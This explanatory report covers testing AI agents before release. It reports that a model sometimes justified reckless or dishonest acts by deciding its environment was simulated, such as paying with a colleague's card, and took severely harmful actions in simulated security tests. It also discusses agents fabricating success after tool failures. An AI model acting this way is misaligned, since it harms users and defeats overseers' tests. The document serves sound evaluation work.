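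Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning, but suggests that because many training environments are simulated, its models "may be biased towards concluding they are in one" when they are uncertain. It does not name training data as the cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL episodes, the model excused a reckless, dishonest or destructive act by reasoning that a website or application was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. Many of these tasks were faulty, with no working version of the intended solution. On the affected kinds of task, the behaviour fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% over training, so RL doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

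This evidence comes from RL with mock websites and applications. The assessment doesn't discuss SFT on traces with invented results, which could carry a similar risk. If a writer model has the agent think "this is only a test account" before it deletes something, masking the loss on tool results still leaves the agent training on that thought. A developer can search for such remarks and remove the traces that contain them, but this will miss traces where the agent acts carelessly without giving a reason.

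Simulated tasks also seem to be part of the remedy. Anthropic takes ordinary training tasks, makes them impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The company left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Researchers continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through RL, using a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the copy's biased reasoning averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 when the two versions split. The behavior a simulated task rewards may therefore matter more than whether the task is simulated.

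The scale comes from simulated tests. When Anthropic recreated the security exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every such run, the newer models correctly stated that their surroundings were fake, so the test can't show whether they would have held back from a real system.

### What to measure before release

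A developer therefore needs to run some tests with real tools, and can limit the harm by using its own accounts. For example, an employee could hold a refundable booking on the airline's live system, and a guard program could block any dangerous call before it reaches the airline. The agent would be using a real service, and the developer would still learn what it tried to do.

**Detecting failed or empty results.** The test should include announced errors, wrong values, incomplete lists and empty replies. Empty replies are easy to misread; Chethan's factory agent treated a failed search as good news. The developer also has to count false alarms, given Kraishan's figure of 26.8% for normal results. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, adds that a fault may lie in the software between the agent and the tool, so the test should run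 the same complete chain that customers will use.

To test how an agent recovers from a tool failure, the developer should compare the final records with those from several fault-free runs, because two such runs often disagree. If a booking change times out, for example, an agent that looks up the booking before retrying should pass, and one that causes a second charge should fail even if the booking has the right date.

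**Confirmation before irreversible steps.** The developer can list the calls that can't be undone and count how often the agent makes one before the customer has heard the terms and agreed. It should also count needless questions, because Plaut's safer models were less helpful. Even if an agent makes no unapproved change in 300 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 10,000 unapproved changes for an airline making a million.

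**Truthful reports.** Many tests of tool use score only the final answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that these tests give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same mark when both count as incorrect. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 100 tasks in which the required tool has already failed, which makes any claim of success easy to check. The tasks include four kinds of pressure from the user, since a customer in a hurry may push an agent towards the answer they want. Agents made far fewer false reports under a policy that tied their claims to the available evidence, and most responses remained useful.

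The scorer also needs the record of calls. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents that extract values from datasheets, with 50 silent failures planted by withholding tools the agent needed to check its work. A score based only on the accuracy of the output flagged none of them, while a program that read the record of calls found all 50. The program's rules matched the planted faults, so it would do less well with unfamiliar ones. For the flight change, the record would show whether the update returned a confirmation. An agent that received only a timeout should tell the customer that it doesn't yet know whether she flies on 4 June.
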